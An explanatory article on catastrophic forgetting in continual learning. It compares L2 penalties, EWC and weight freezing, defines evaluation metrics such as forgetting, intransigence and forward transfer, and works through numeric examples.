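# EWC, L2 penalties and PackNet: protecting old tasks in sequential training, and the cost to learning new ones

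## Why a network forgets when it is trained on one task after another

Continual learning is machine learning from a stream of data whose make-up changes over time. The stream is often a task sequence, in which a model trains on one task after another and no longer has access to the data from earlier ones. When a neural network learns a new task this way, its performance on the old ones usually drops quickly and sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Some remedies penalise changes to the weights that old tasks use, while others freeze those weights and leave the rest for new tasks. Both approaches can make new tasks harder to learn.

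*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that learning a new task would cause little forgetting, because the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data wiped out most of what simple networks had learned. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less in comparable conditions. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) lists later reports of the problem in image classifiers, game-playing agents and large language models.

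### How steps for one task undo another

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A loss function summarizes the network's errors on the training examples as a single number, the loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and a gradient step changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

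Even a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, can forget. Task A's target output is 1 for the input (1, 1), so its squared-error loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². If both weights start at zero, they receive the same gradient and settle at 0.5, where the loss is 0. Task B's target output is 1 for the input (1, 0), so its loss is (w₁ − 1)². When training switches to task B, the gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1 for w₁ and zero for w₂. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises w₁ to 0.6, the second raises it to 0.68, and later steps bring it to 1. This reduces task B's loss from 0.25 to 0, but it also raises the output on task A's input from 1 to 1.5 and task A's loss from 0 to 0.25.

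Task B's loss contains no term for task A, so training on B does nothing to preserve performance on A. This unprotected training from the current weights is called fine-tuning and is the usual baseline. Yet the weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 solve both tasks, and training on both examples together would have found them, so lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting. The same is true of real networks: van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that forgets under sequential training can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved.

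How much a given change of weights costs the old task depends on its direction. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, use the standard approximation

L_A(after) − L_A(before) ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw,

where Δw is the change in the weights and H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of task A's loss at the weights found for task A. There is no first-order term because the slope there is about zero. In the two-weight example, fine-tuning made the change (0.5, 0), which costs 0.25. The change (0.5, −0.5), which leads to the joint solution, is longer (0.71 against 0.5) and costs nothing, because task A's loss is flat in that direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained image classifiers. After five tasks, the fine-tuned network lay closer to the first task's weights than the jointly trained network did, and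 it was much worse at the first task. A small total change is thus no guarantee against forgetting.

Accuracy on an old task can fall even while the weights still store what the network learned. Palit and colleagues trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though none of its facts reappeared, and then declined slowly. They traced the collapse to a shift common to all the internal representations, which hid the old facts, and the slow decline to changes specific to individual facts. Subtracting the common shift removed the collapse. A test score soon after a change of task may therefore overstate the lasting damage.

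### Why there is room for a second task

Penalties and frozen weights both assume that many weight settings solve task A and that training can reach one that also solves task B. In the two-weight example, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 solves task A, and one point on that line also solves task B.

Some of the weight settings that work equally well for task A are no help in learning task B. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes how two hidden units can be swapped, along with their weights, without changing the network's outputs. With common activation functions such as ReLU, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged. In both cases, the new setting computes the same function on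 every input, including task B's. Task B needs settings that give the same outputs on task A's data but different outputs elsewhere.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) estimated this spare capacity in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They took a network for recognising handwritten digits, with 199,210 weights, and confined its training to a random subspace with few dimensions, which they enlarged until the network reached 90% of its normal performance. About 750 dimensions sufficed, or 0.4% of the total. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the figure varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the additional weights mostly added redundancy. A stricter threshold than 90% would raise the figure, however, and matching a well-tuned network's full performance could take nearly as many dimensions as the network has weights.

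In newer measurements, the amount of slack varied widely with the network's width and depth. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured the share of directions in which a digit classifier's weights can move without changing its outputs on 10,000 training images. In the second hidden layer, these free directions made up 6.7% of the total when the layers were 32 units wide and 87.9% when they were 256 wide. At a width of 128, going from two to five hidden layers cut the share from 79.9% to zero. When they added photographs of house numbers to the analysis, 96.7–99.4% of the hidden layers' free directions stayed free. Moving the weights along them would not change the outputs on the photographs either, so a new task made of such images would at first get no gradient there and could not readily use those directions.

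Mirzadeh and colleagues provide more direct support. Starting from the first task's weights, they continued training on the data of both tasks. The first task's loss stayed low along the straight line between the starting weights and the solution they reached. This result held for up to 20 image tasks, but not when they destroyed the structure that the tasks shared, such as low-level image features or consistent labels. Some pairs of tasks have no joint solution. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) deliberately uses such a pair, in which task A maps (1, 0) to 1 and (0, 1) to 0, and task B reverses the answers. The system could do both only if it received a signal indicating which task it faces.

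Widening a network gives it more room, and *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) reports that this reduces forgetting. In the experiments of *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023), however, widening helped only when training on each task stopped before the network reached high accuracy. When trained to convergence, wide networks forgot as much as narrow ones.

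### Stability, plasticity and two ways to protect weights

Stability is how well a network keeps its performance on old tasks, and plasticity is how well and how fast it can learn a new one. They conflict because tasks share weights. Khilar (2026), in *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem*, notes that tasks on disjoint sets of weights would not interfere. In the two-weight example, both tasks use w₁. If w₁ is held at 0.5, task B's loss cannot drop below 0.25, but if w₁ is allowed to change, performance on task A gets worse unless w₂ changes to compensate.

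A soft constraint lets every weight change but adds a penalty to the new task's loss that grows as the weights move away from their stored old values. An L2 penalty is equally strong for every weight, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) applies a stronger penalty to weights that matter more to old tasks. A hard constraint freezes the weights that an old task uses and stores a mask, a list of the weights switched on for that task. PackNet, the best-known method of this kind, sets the least useful weights to zero after each task and trains them on the next one.

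Old tasks can still degrade under a soft constraint. Freezing a task's weights keeps that task intact but leaves fewer free weights for later tasks. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) reports that EWC's accumulated penalties can also over-constrain the network and impair new learning. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) says more broadly that methods which limit plasticity reduce forgetting "at the cost of choking the further learning process".

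Training on the old data again can prevent much of this forgetting. Joint training uses the data of all tasks at once, and replay keeps examples from old tasks and trains on them alongside the new ones. Often neither is possible. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) name privacy and memory limits as obstacles in *Three scenarios for continual learning*. The data may also be lost, or a model trained by someone else may have come without it. Storage is a further problem in long sequences. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), who introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, expect the amount of stored and replayed material to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

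### Three forms of task sequence

The difficulty depends heavily on what the network must do at test time, and mainly on whether it is told the task identity, meaning which task an input belongs to. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three forms of the problem, which split MNIST illustrates well. Split MNIST divides MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of the ten handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each.

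- In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task identity. Told that an image comes from the task "0 or 1", it only has to choose between those two.
- In domain-incremental learning, the identity is unknown but every task has the same possible outputs. The network answers "first or second digit of its pair" without knowing the pair.
- In class-incremental learning, the identity is unknown and each task adds new classes. The network must say which of the ten digits it sees.

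The form also determines whether tasks can have separate heads, or output layers. If the network is told which task each input belongs to, each task can have its own head. Training on task B then leaves task A's head unchanged, so only the layers below it can drift. Without task identity, all tasks normally share one head, which for split MNIST has two outputs in the domain-incremental form and ten in the class-incremental form. Task-specific masks also require task identity, since the network must be told which mask to apply.

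The 2022 study ran the same methods under all three forms, on split MNIST and split CIFAR-100. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over all tasks after training on the last one.

| Sequence | Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | Fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
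| | EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| | Replay, 100 images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| | Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| | EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| | Replay, 100 images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| | Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The 19.9% for fine-tuning is about what a network would score if it got only the last pair of digits right. EWC closes most of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training when task identity is known, but hardly any of it in the class-incremental form. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suggest this is because a network that preserves the distinction between 0 and 1 while learning to tell 2 from 3 never learns to tell 1 from 2.

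The same study also divided its budget of weights into a small separate network for each task. In the task-incremental setting, these networks reached 99.6% on split MNIST and 76.8% on split CIFAR-100, slightly above EWC, and by design they cannot forget. So when task identity is available, a good score alone doesn't justify using a protected shared network. It also has to carry something useful from one task to the next.

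### The standard test sequences

Permuted MNIST is the oldest of the task sequences that recur in this field. Each task uses all ten digits but applies its own fixed, random shuffle to the pixels, so the tasks are equally hard and keep the same labels. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on it. By 2022, researchers considered it too artificial and had mostly replaced it with split MNIST and split CIFAR-100.

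The other two sequences come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. For the Atari sequence, Kirkpatrick and colleagues randomly chose ten video games from those that a standard agent plays at human level or better. They trained a single agent on these games in turn, sometimes returning to earlier ones. Each game's score is capped at 1, which represents human level, so the highest possible total is 10. Without protection, the total stayed below 1. Atari games have little in common, so they are poorly suited to showing whether learning one task helps with the next.

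Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World to fill that gap. A simulated robot arm learns ten related tasks, including hammering, closing a faucet and pulling out a peg, with one million steps of practice on each, and then goes through all ten again. Each task has its own head. The first version inherited faults in its reward functions. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) used corrected versions of the tasks, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) presents a newer simulated suite that includes an arm-reaching scenario modelled on Continual World.

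## Measuring what is kept and what can still be learned

Most studies of sequential training report one main score, the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence. A network that learned every task well and then partly forgot the old ones can get the same score as a network that kept the old tasks but learned the later ones badly. To distinguish them, researchers need to track accuracy on each task throughout the sequence.

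### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, record test accuracy in a matrix. After training on each task, they test the network on all T tasks and enter the results as a row, so R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The diagonal gives the accuracy on each task just after the network has learned it. Entries below the diagonal give the accuracy on earlier tasks after later training, and entries above it give the accuracy on tasks the network has not yet trained on.

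The invented example below has three tasks and omits the entries above the diagonal. One network is trained with fine-tuning and the other with a strong penalty on weight changes.

| After training on | Fine-tuning: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | Strong penalty: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | | | 0.95 | | |
| Task 2 | 0.40 | 0.94 | | 0.94 | 0.70 | |
| Task 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

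Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, which is 0.57 for fine-tuning and 0.73 for the penalty. Forgetting is the average drop from the diagonal to the last row, over every task except the last:

forgetting = Σ [R(j, j) − R(T, j)] / (T − 1), summed over j = 1 to T − 1.

The fine-tuned network lost 0.65 on task 1 and 0.49 on task 2, so its forgetting, the average of the two, is 0.57. The penalised network lost 0.01 on each. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call the same quantity backward transfer and report it with the opposite sign, so forgetting appears as a negative number in their tables.

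Other studies change the formula slightly. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) measure forgetting as the drop from the network's best accuracy on a task at any point before it trained on the current one. If accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each task in turn, forgetting is 0.3 by this measure and 0.2 measured from the diagonal. Wołczyk and colleagues start from the diagonal but average over all tasks, including the last, whose forgetting is always zero. That would lower the fine-tuned network's figure in the earlier example from 0.57 to 0.38.

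The penalty wins on average accuracy and on forgetting, but it loses on the diagonal, where fine-tuning averages 0.95 and the penalty 0.73. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) calls this mean "learning accuracy" and uses it to measure plasticity. It follows from the definitions that

average accuracy = learning accuracy − forgetting × (T − 1)/T.

For the penalised network this gives 0.733 − 0.01 × 2/3 = 0.727. Its learning accuracy was 0.21 lower than with fine-tuning, but it lost 0.37 less to forgetting, so its final average was 0.16 higher. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) also notes that the final average mixes retention with current performance and does not isolate plasticity.

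The equation also shows a weakness in a rule of thumb from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who prefer the model with larger backward and forward transfer when two models have similar average accuracy. If the averages are equal, the model that forgot less must also have had lower learning accuracy, so preferring larger backward transfer means preferring the model that initially learned less.

### The shortfall against a fresh network

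An accuracy of 0.55 on task 3 could mean that the penalty limited learning or that task 3 is hard. An evaluator can check by training a fresh network, with the same architecture and new random weights, on task 3 alone. If fresh networks reach 0.95 on every task in the example, the penalised network falls short by 0.25 on task 2 and 0.40 on task 3, an average of 0.325. The fine-tuned network's average shortfall is 0.005. These averages exclude task 1 because neither network had an earlier task to protect while learning it.

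| Measure | Fine-tuning | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at the end | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Forgetting | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Learning accuracy | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Shortfall against a fresh network, tasks 2 and 3 | 0.005 | 0.325 |

Fine-tuning is also a useful comparison because its shortfall measures the effect of starting from old weights without any protection. In the example, the penalty therefore accounts for 0.32 of the 0.325 shortfall.

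Chaudhry and colleagues introduced this kind of measure under the name "intransigence", the inability to learn new tasks. For task k it is the accuracy of a reference network minus R(k, k), so lower is better. Their reference is trained jointly on the data of all tasks up to k, rather than on the new task alone. *Knowing when we do not know* (2021) considers access to all that data too strong an assumption and trains the reference on each task in isolation, as in the example above. The term "intransigence" therefore does not specify which reference a study used.

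The choice matters most when all tasks share one head. On split CIFAR-100 with a shared head, Chaudhry and colleagues measured an intransigence of −0.06 for fine-tuning, so it beat the joint reference on the classes it had just learned. This is probably because the fine-tuned network mostly answers with its newest classes, while the joint network has to tell them apart from all the earlier ones. With separate heads, fine-tuning had an intransigence of 0.02 and forgetting of 0.36, while the study's own variant of EWC had an intransigence of 0.07 and forgetting of 0.001.

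The same study shows that average accuracy alone can be a poor guide for tuning the penalty strength. When the researchers raised λ 100,000-fold for their EWC variant on split MNIST, average accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 79.1%. Forgetting fell from 0.19 to 0.13, but intransigence, the shortfall in learning new tasks, rose from 0.10 to 0.24.

### Measures that share the name forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "forward transfer" for accuracy on a task before any training on it. They take the entries just above the diagonal, subtract the accuracy b of an untrained network and average the result:

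zero-shot forward transfer = Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)] / (T − 1), summed over i = 2 to T.

If a network scores 0.15 on task 2 after training only on task 1, and an untrained network scores 0.10, then task 2 contributes 0.05. The formula doesn't measure how well the network learns task 2 once training starts. If each task has its own head, the new head is still untrained at that point, so the result is a poor measure even of what the network learned from earlier tasks.

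In practice, zero-shot forward transfer may not distinguish between methods. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on ten biomedical text datasets in sequence, using ten methods and eight task orders. In the first order, final average accuracy ranged from 23% to 73% across the methods, while zero-shot forward transfer stayed between −22.9 and −21.5 percentage points. Changing the task order had a larger effect on forward transfer, moving it from −21.2 to −33.0 for fine-tuning.

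Wołczyk and colleagues give the same name to a comparison of learning curves. They plot the success rate during training on task i and take the area under the curve, AUC, scaled so that constant perfect performance gives 1. They do the same for a fresh network trained on that task alone, and call its area AUCᵇ. Forward transfer on the task is then

FT = (AUC − AUCᵇ) / (1 − AUCᵇ).

If the protected network's area is 0.5 and the fresh network's is 0.6, forward transfer is (0.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = −0.25. The denominator is the gap between the fresh network's area and the maximum of 1. This gap is small on easy tasks, so the same loss of area gives a more negative score. If the fresh network's area is 0.9 and the protected network's is 0.8, the loss is still 0.1, but forward transfer is −1. The formula divides by zero if the fresh network is perfect throughout, so Continual World leaves out trivial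 tasks.

Area also combines speed with the level finally reached. A success rate that climbs evenly from 0 to 1 has an area of 0.5, and so does one that jumps to 0.5 at once and stays there, even though the first network learns slowly and the second stops improving. Only the learning curves show this difference, and drawing them requires testing more than once per task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest adding rows to the matrix for the extra tests, so that each column becomes a learning curve.

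In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) summarize the early part of such curves as the average accuracy over the first few batches of each new task, including batch zero. Faster learning raises this average, but without a comparison to a freshly initialized network, we can't tell from it alone whether earlier training helped or hurt.

Two more definitions of forward transfer add to the confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) defines it as just-learned accuracy minus that of a fresh network, which is the shortfall with its sign reversed. In the example, the penalty's forward transfer would be −0.325. In *CORA*, a set of reinforcement learning benchmarks, Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021) measure how training on one task changes the agent's score on a later task before it trains on that task. They concede that comparing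 with independently trained agents might be the most accurate method, but reject it because it roughly doubles the computation.

### Testing with a few examples

Learning accuracy can miss a slowdown in learning, because a network given enough data and training steps may still reach a high score on each new task. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested how well networks learn a task from a handful of examples.

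The researchers saved a copy of the network after every task in a sequence. Starting from each copy, they took ten gradient steps on 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples from one task, past or future, and then measured accuracy on that task's full test set. They also tested every copy without examples, which gives the ordinary accuracy matrix. A sequence of 20 tasks therefore required 2,000 tests (20 copies × 20 tasks × 5 example counts, including zero).

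The study covered five image sequences:

- split MNIST
- split CIFAR-100
- CIFAR-100 divided at random into 20 tasks of five classes
- CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks of five closely related classes, so that different tasks have less in common
- rotated MNIST, in which each of 20 tasks turns the digits by about another 20 degrees

On each sequence, the researchers compared six methods: fine-tuning, EWC, plain replay and three others that store old examples. Of those three, DER++ also replays the network's old outputs, A-GEM alters gradient steps that would raise the average loss on the stored examples, and MER combines replay with training meant to make later learning easier.

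Learning accuracy was roughly the same for all methods on every sequence, but accuracy on future tasks after ten examples differed. EWC did well on the short split MNIST sequence but fell sharply behind on the longer ones. On the 20-task sequences, its score declined after the first few tasks, while fine-tuning and replay improved slightly. The last tasks in rotated MNIST resemble the first because the digits have turned almost full circle, and every method except EWC benefited from that similarity.

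This is direct evidence, though from only one setting, that a penalty can erode the ability to learn quickly while the usual measure of plasticity stays high. Inamdar and colleagues ran EWC only at λ = 10, a value from earlier work, so their results do not show whether a weaker penalty would have avoided the decline. They also do not say whether the penalty stayed on during the ten adaptation steps. If it did, it may have limited how much the weights could change; otherwise, the earlier training under EWC had left them at a worse starting point. They also tried training the network in advance on a few examples from upcoming tasks, which improved accuracy on later tasks for most methods but helped EWC little on rotated MNIST.

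On the 20-task random split of CIFAR-100, EWC and fine-tuning had the best scores for future tasks on the study's own measure of adaptation speed. For each network, Inamdar and colleagues plot error against the number of examples, rescale the curve so that its highest error is 1 and its lowest is 0, and take the area under it. A smaller area means faster adaptation. Because of the rescaling, the score doesn't reflect how accurate the network becomes. For example, if one network goes from 20% to 30% accuracy after five examples and then stops improving, while another goes from 20% to 50% after five and 80% after ten, their areas are 0.25 and 0.5. The network that ends at 30% gets the better speed score. EWC's good speed score is therefore compatible with its poor accuracy after ten examples, and speed scores should be reported alongside final accuracy.

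The results for old tasks weaken the case for strong protection. Without examples, the fine-tuned network's accuracy was often close to chance on tasks it had learned earlier. Five examples brought it nearly back to its previous best, close to the accuracy of methods that had replayed old data throughout. On some sequences, even one or two examples per class made a large difference. The gain was much greater than on tasks the network had never seen, so it must have retained something from the earlier training. Palit and colleagues' language model likewise still held facts that it could no longer recall.

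If an old task returns with a few labelled examples, a short refresher may thus recover most of what fine-tuning lost, so a strong penalty offers less benefit to offset the harm it does to new learning. A refresher does not help a system that must answer correctly on an old task immediately, or one whose old data no one is allowed to keep, and that restriction is often why people use penalties. It also requires knowing which task has returned. Inamdar and colleagues tested each refreshed copy only on the task it had been refreshed for, so the experiment does not show how performance changed on the others.

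### What a fair report has to include

A study of a protection method should report the accuracy of fresh networks on every task, trained with the same data and number of steps. The extra training is less of a burden when a study compares several methods, because the same fresh networks can be used for all of them. The fresh networks also need to be tuned well, since a badly tuned one would make any protected network look good. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their forward transfer measure depends on the settings of the underlying learning algorithm.

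The report should also show learning curves on the new tasks for the protected, fine-tuned and fresh networks. These show whether a protected network learns more slowly, levels off at lower performance, or both.

Results from a single task order can mislead. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, final average accuracy across eight task orders ranged from 51.9% to 69.9% with an L2 penalty and from 41.3% to 56.2% with EWC. The L2 penalty beat replay in two of those orders and did worse in the other six. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested all 24 orders of four tasks in predicting the movement of road users, using fine-tuning and three methods that store old examples, but no weight penalties. Order accounted for 65–91% of the variation in error on the current task and in backward transfer, and at least 90% of this effect was due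 to the choice of first task. Networks that began with the smallest task learned it badly, so their later improvement on it counted as favourable backward transfer.

Each task order also needs several runs from different random starting weights. In Li and colleagues' study, two orders that differed only in their last two tasks gave exactly opposite rankings of the four methods. The researchers traced this to chance differences on the first task, which both orders shared. Wołczyk and colleagues typically use 20 runs and report confidence intervals.

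Finally, readers need to know how the researchers chose the penalty strength. Researchers usually try several values on the whole sequence and keep the one with the best final average, as Wołczyk and colleagues do. This uses data from future tasks, which a real system would not have, and it rewards less forgetting even when the model learns new tasks less well. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) instead tuned methods on one dataset and tested them on another with the same number of tasks and classes. Across more than 8,000 experiments in class-incremental learning, most of the leading methods failed to match their published performance.

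There are other ways to avoid tuning on the test sequence. Because penalty methods are sensitive to penalty strength, the A-GEM study by Chaudhry and colleagues set aside three of its 20 tasks for tuning and evaluated on the remaining 17. *Class-incremental learning* (2020) tunes with only the current task's data. It first runs a search with fine-tuning to find how well the network can learn that task, then sets the protection strength in a second phase called "stability decay". Whatever the procedure, results at several strengths are more informative than results at one, because they show how much new learning is lost with each reduction in forgetting.

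## Penalising every change equally: the L2 penalty

The simplest soft constraint makes every weight equally costly to move. Training on task B then minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (c/2) Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where L_B is task B's own loss, the sum runs over all weights, and wᵢ* is the anchor of weight i, its value at the end of task A. The factor c is the penalty strength, which other works write as λ, α or μ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues picture a quadratic penalty as a spring that ties each weight to its old value. Under the L2 penalty, all the springs are equally stiff.

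### Applying the penalty

The gradient of the penalty with respect to weight i is c(wᵢ − wᵢ*). With step size η, a training step becomes

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η [∂L_B/∂wᵢ + c(wᵢ − wᵢ*)].

At the first step every weight is still at its anchor, so the penalty has no effect. Its pull then grows in proportion to the distance moved. The whole procedure is short:

1. Train on task A and save a copy of the weights.
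2. Start task B from those weights and add the penalty to its loss. A new head has no old values, so leave it out or give it a separate penalty.
3. Choose c, usually by trying values a constant factor apart.
4. Train as usual, then replace the saved copy with the new weights before the next task.

The method stores one extra number per weight, however long the sequence, and needs no data from old tasks.

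No value of c works everywhere. *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (Smith, Tian and colleagues, 2022) used 0.5 for an image classifier trained from scratch, 0.1 for the same classifier with pretraining and 1 for a larger pretrained model. The right value also depends on how the code computes the loss. If the code sums the loss over a batch of 64 examples instead of averaging it, the same c is 64 times weaker relative to the loss. Some papers leave out the factor ½, which doubles the effect of a given c.

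### Where the weights end up

For a quadratic loss, the result of training has an exact formula. Suppose that task B's loss is ½ Σ hᵢ(wᵢ − bᵢ)², where bᵢ is the best value of weight i for task B and hᵢ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises away from bᵢ. Training settles where the total gradient is zero:

hᵢ(wᵢ − bᵢ) + c(wᵢ − wᵢ*) = 0.

Solving for wᵢ gives

wᵢ = (hᵢ bᵢ + c wᵢ*) / (hᵢ + c).

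Each weight ends at a weighted average of its old value and the new task's optimum. It stops halfway if c equals the curvature hᵢ, and hardly moves if c is very large. If c is zero, the formula describes fine-tuning.

In a real network the weights interact, so the formula doesn't hold for each weight separately. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) approximates the new task's loss as quadratic and shows that the same average holds along each eigenvector of the loss's Hessian. Under this approximation, moving along one eigenvector doesn't change the loss's slope along the others.

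The formula doesn't include task A's curvature, so how far a weight moves depends on c and on how much the move helps task B, but not on how much it harms task A.

### Why one strength does not suit every weight

A small example with two weights shows the consequence. Task A has its optimum at (0, 0) and curvatures of 10 and 0.1, so a change in the first weight costs it 100 times as much as an equal change in the second. Task B has its optimum at (1, 1) and a curvature of 1 for both weights:

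L_A = ½ (10w₁² + 0.1w₂²)

L_B = ½ [(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]

Training on task A has left both weights at 0, where task B's loss is 1. With the penalty added, both weights end at 1/(1 + c).

| c | Both weights end at | Loss A | Loss B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fine-tuning) | 1.00 | 5.050 | 0.000 | 5.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.174 | 0.008 | 4.182 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.263 | 0.250 | 1.513 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.140 | 0.694 | 0.835 |
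| 10 | 0.09 | 0.042 | 0.826 | 0.868 |

With the L2 penalty, the lowest sum of the two tasks' losses is 0.835, at c of about 5, which leaves task B with 69% of its original loss. Joint training on both tasks would reach a sum of 0.5 by moving the weights to (0.09, 0.91). The penalty moves the first weight to 0.09 at c = 10 and the second to 0.91 at c = 0.1, so no single c gives both.

Each choice of c therefore fails on one of the weights. At c = 10, the penalty holds the second weight at 0.09 instead of 0.91, which lowers task A's loss by only 0.04 and raises task B's by 0.41. At c = 0.1, the first weight moves to 0.91, which alone adds 4.13 to task A's loss. In this example, the ideal strength for each weight equals task A's curvature for that weight, so a single c would be ideal for both only if the two curvatures were equal.

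Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, prove a similar conflict for two linear regression tasks that share an optimal solution. Raising c reduces forgetting but makes the new task harder to learn. For moderately different tasks, a well-tuned c gives a tolerable balance, but they also construct very different tasks that joint training can solve and the L2 penalty cannot at any strength. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the conflict in a neural network trained on permuted MNIST, where the L2 penalty reduced forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly.

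A strong penalty can also destabilise training. In the example, gradient steps converge only if η(1 + c) is below 2. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.1, each weight goes to 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.091. With a step size of 0.2, the weights swing back and forth ever more widely, although the same step size works well without the penalty. If a network learns poorly under a large c, lowering the step size is a sensible first step before concluding that the penalty has removed its plasticity.

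### Step size and the length of the sequence

Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty, because it also keeps the weights near their old values. In the example, a single step of size 0.1 without any penalty takes both weights to 0.1, the same value the penalty gives at c = 9. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) analyses early stopping in this way and finds that the best step size shrinks as the number of tasks grows. A comparison of the L2 penalty with fine-tuning should therefore use the same step size and number of steps for both, or tune them separately for each.

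The best penalty strength c also depends on the number of tasks. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, studied a sequence of T regression tasks, using the same c throughout and penalising changes from the previous task's weights. They proved that the best c grows roughly as T/ln T, and found similar behaviour in a small neural network on data made from MNIST. A practitioner can thus tune c on a short sequence and scale it up for a longer one. For example, going from 10 tasks to 100 means multiplying c by about 5.

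The rule requires knowing the length of the sequence in advance. The proof also assumes that the tasks are random variations on a common solution and that the inputs vary equally in every direction. The second assumption makes every weight about equally important for the old tasks, which removes the difficulty in the two-weight example. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026) also finds that a well-scaled L2 penalty is close to optimal in a linear model of classification, but that it does not exploit sparsity, where only a few weights matter.

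### Three penalties called L2

An L2 penalty is based on the squared distance between the network's weights and a reference point, and papers use three different reference points. Only the penalty toward the old weights directly protects the previous task. A penalty toward zero, usually called weight decay, keeps the weights small. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) introduced L2 Init, a penalty toward the random initial weights. Researchers use weight decay and L2 Init to keep a network trainable over many tasks.

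In the two-weight example the old weights happen to be zero, so the first two penalties coincide. They differ for a weight that started at 0.4, ended task A at 2 and has its optimum for task B at 2.4. With a curvature and a penalty strength of 1, the results are:

| Penalty toward | Weight ends at | If task B does not depend on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Old value, 2 | 2.2 | stays at 2 |
| Zero | 1.2 | shrinks to 0 |
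| Initial value, 0.4 | 1.4 | returns to 0.4 |

Fine-tuning would move this weight to 2.4, which is 0.4 away from its old value. Weight decay moves it 0.8 away and L2 Init 0.6. The last column shows that both penalties also gradually erase weights that the new task doesn't need, even though an old task may still depend on them. For L2 Init this is deliberate, since it returns unused weights to a state from which they can learn quickly.

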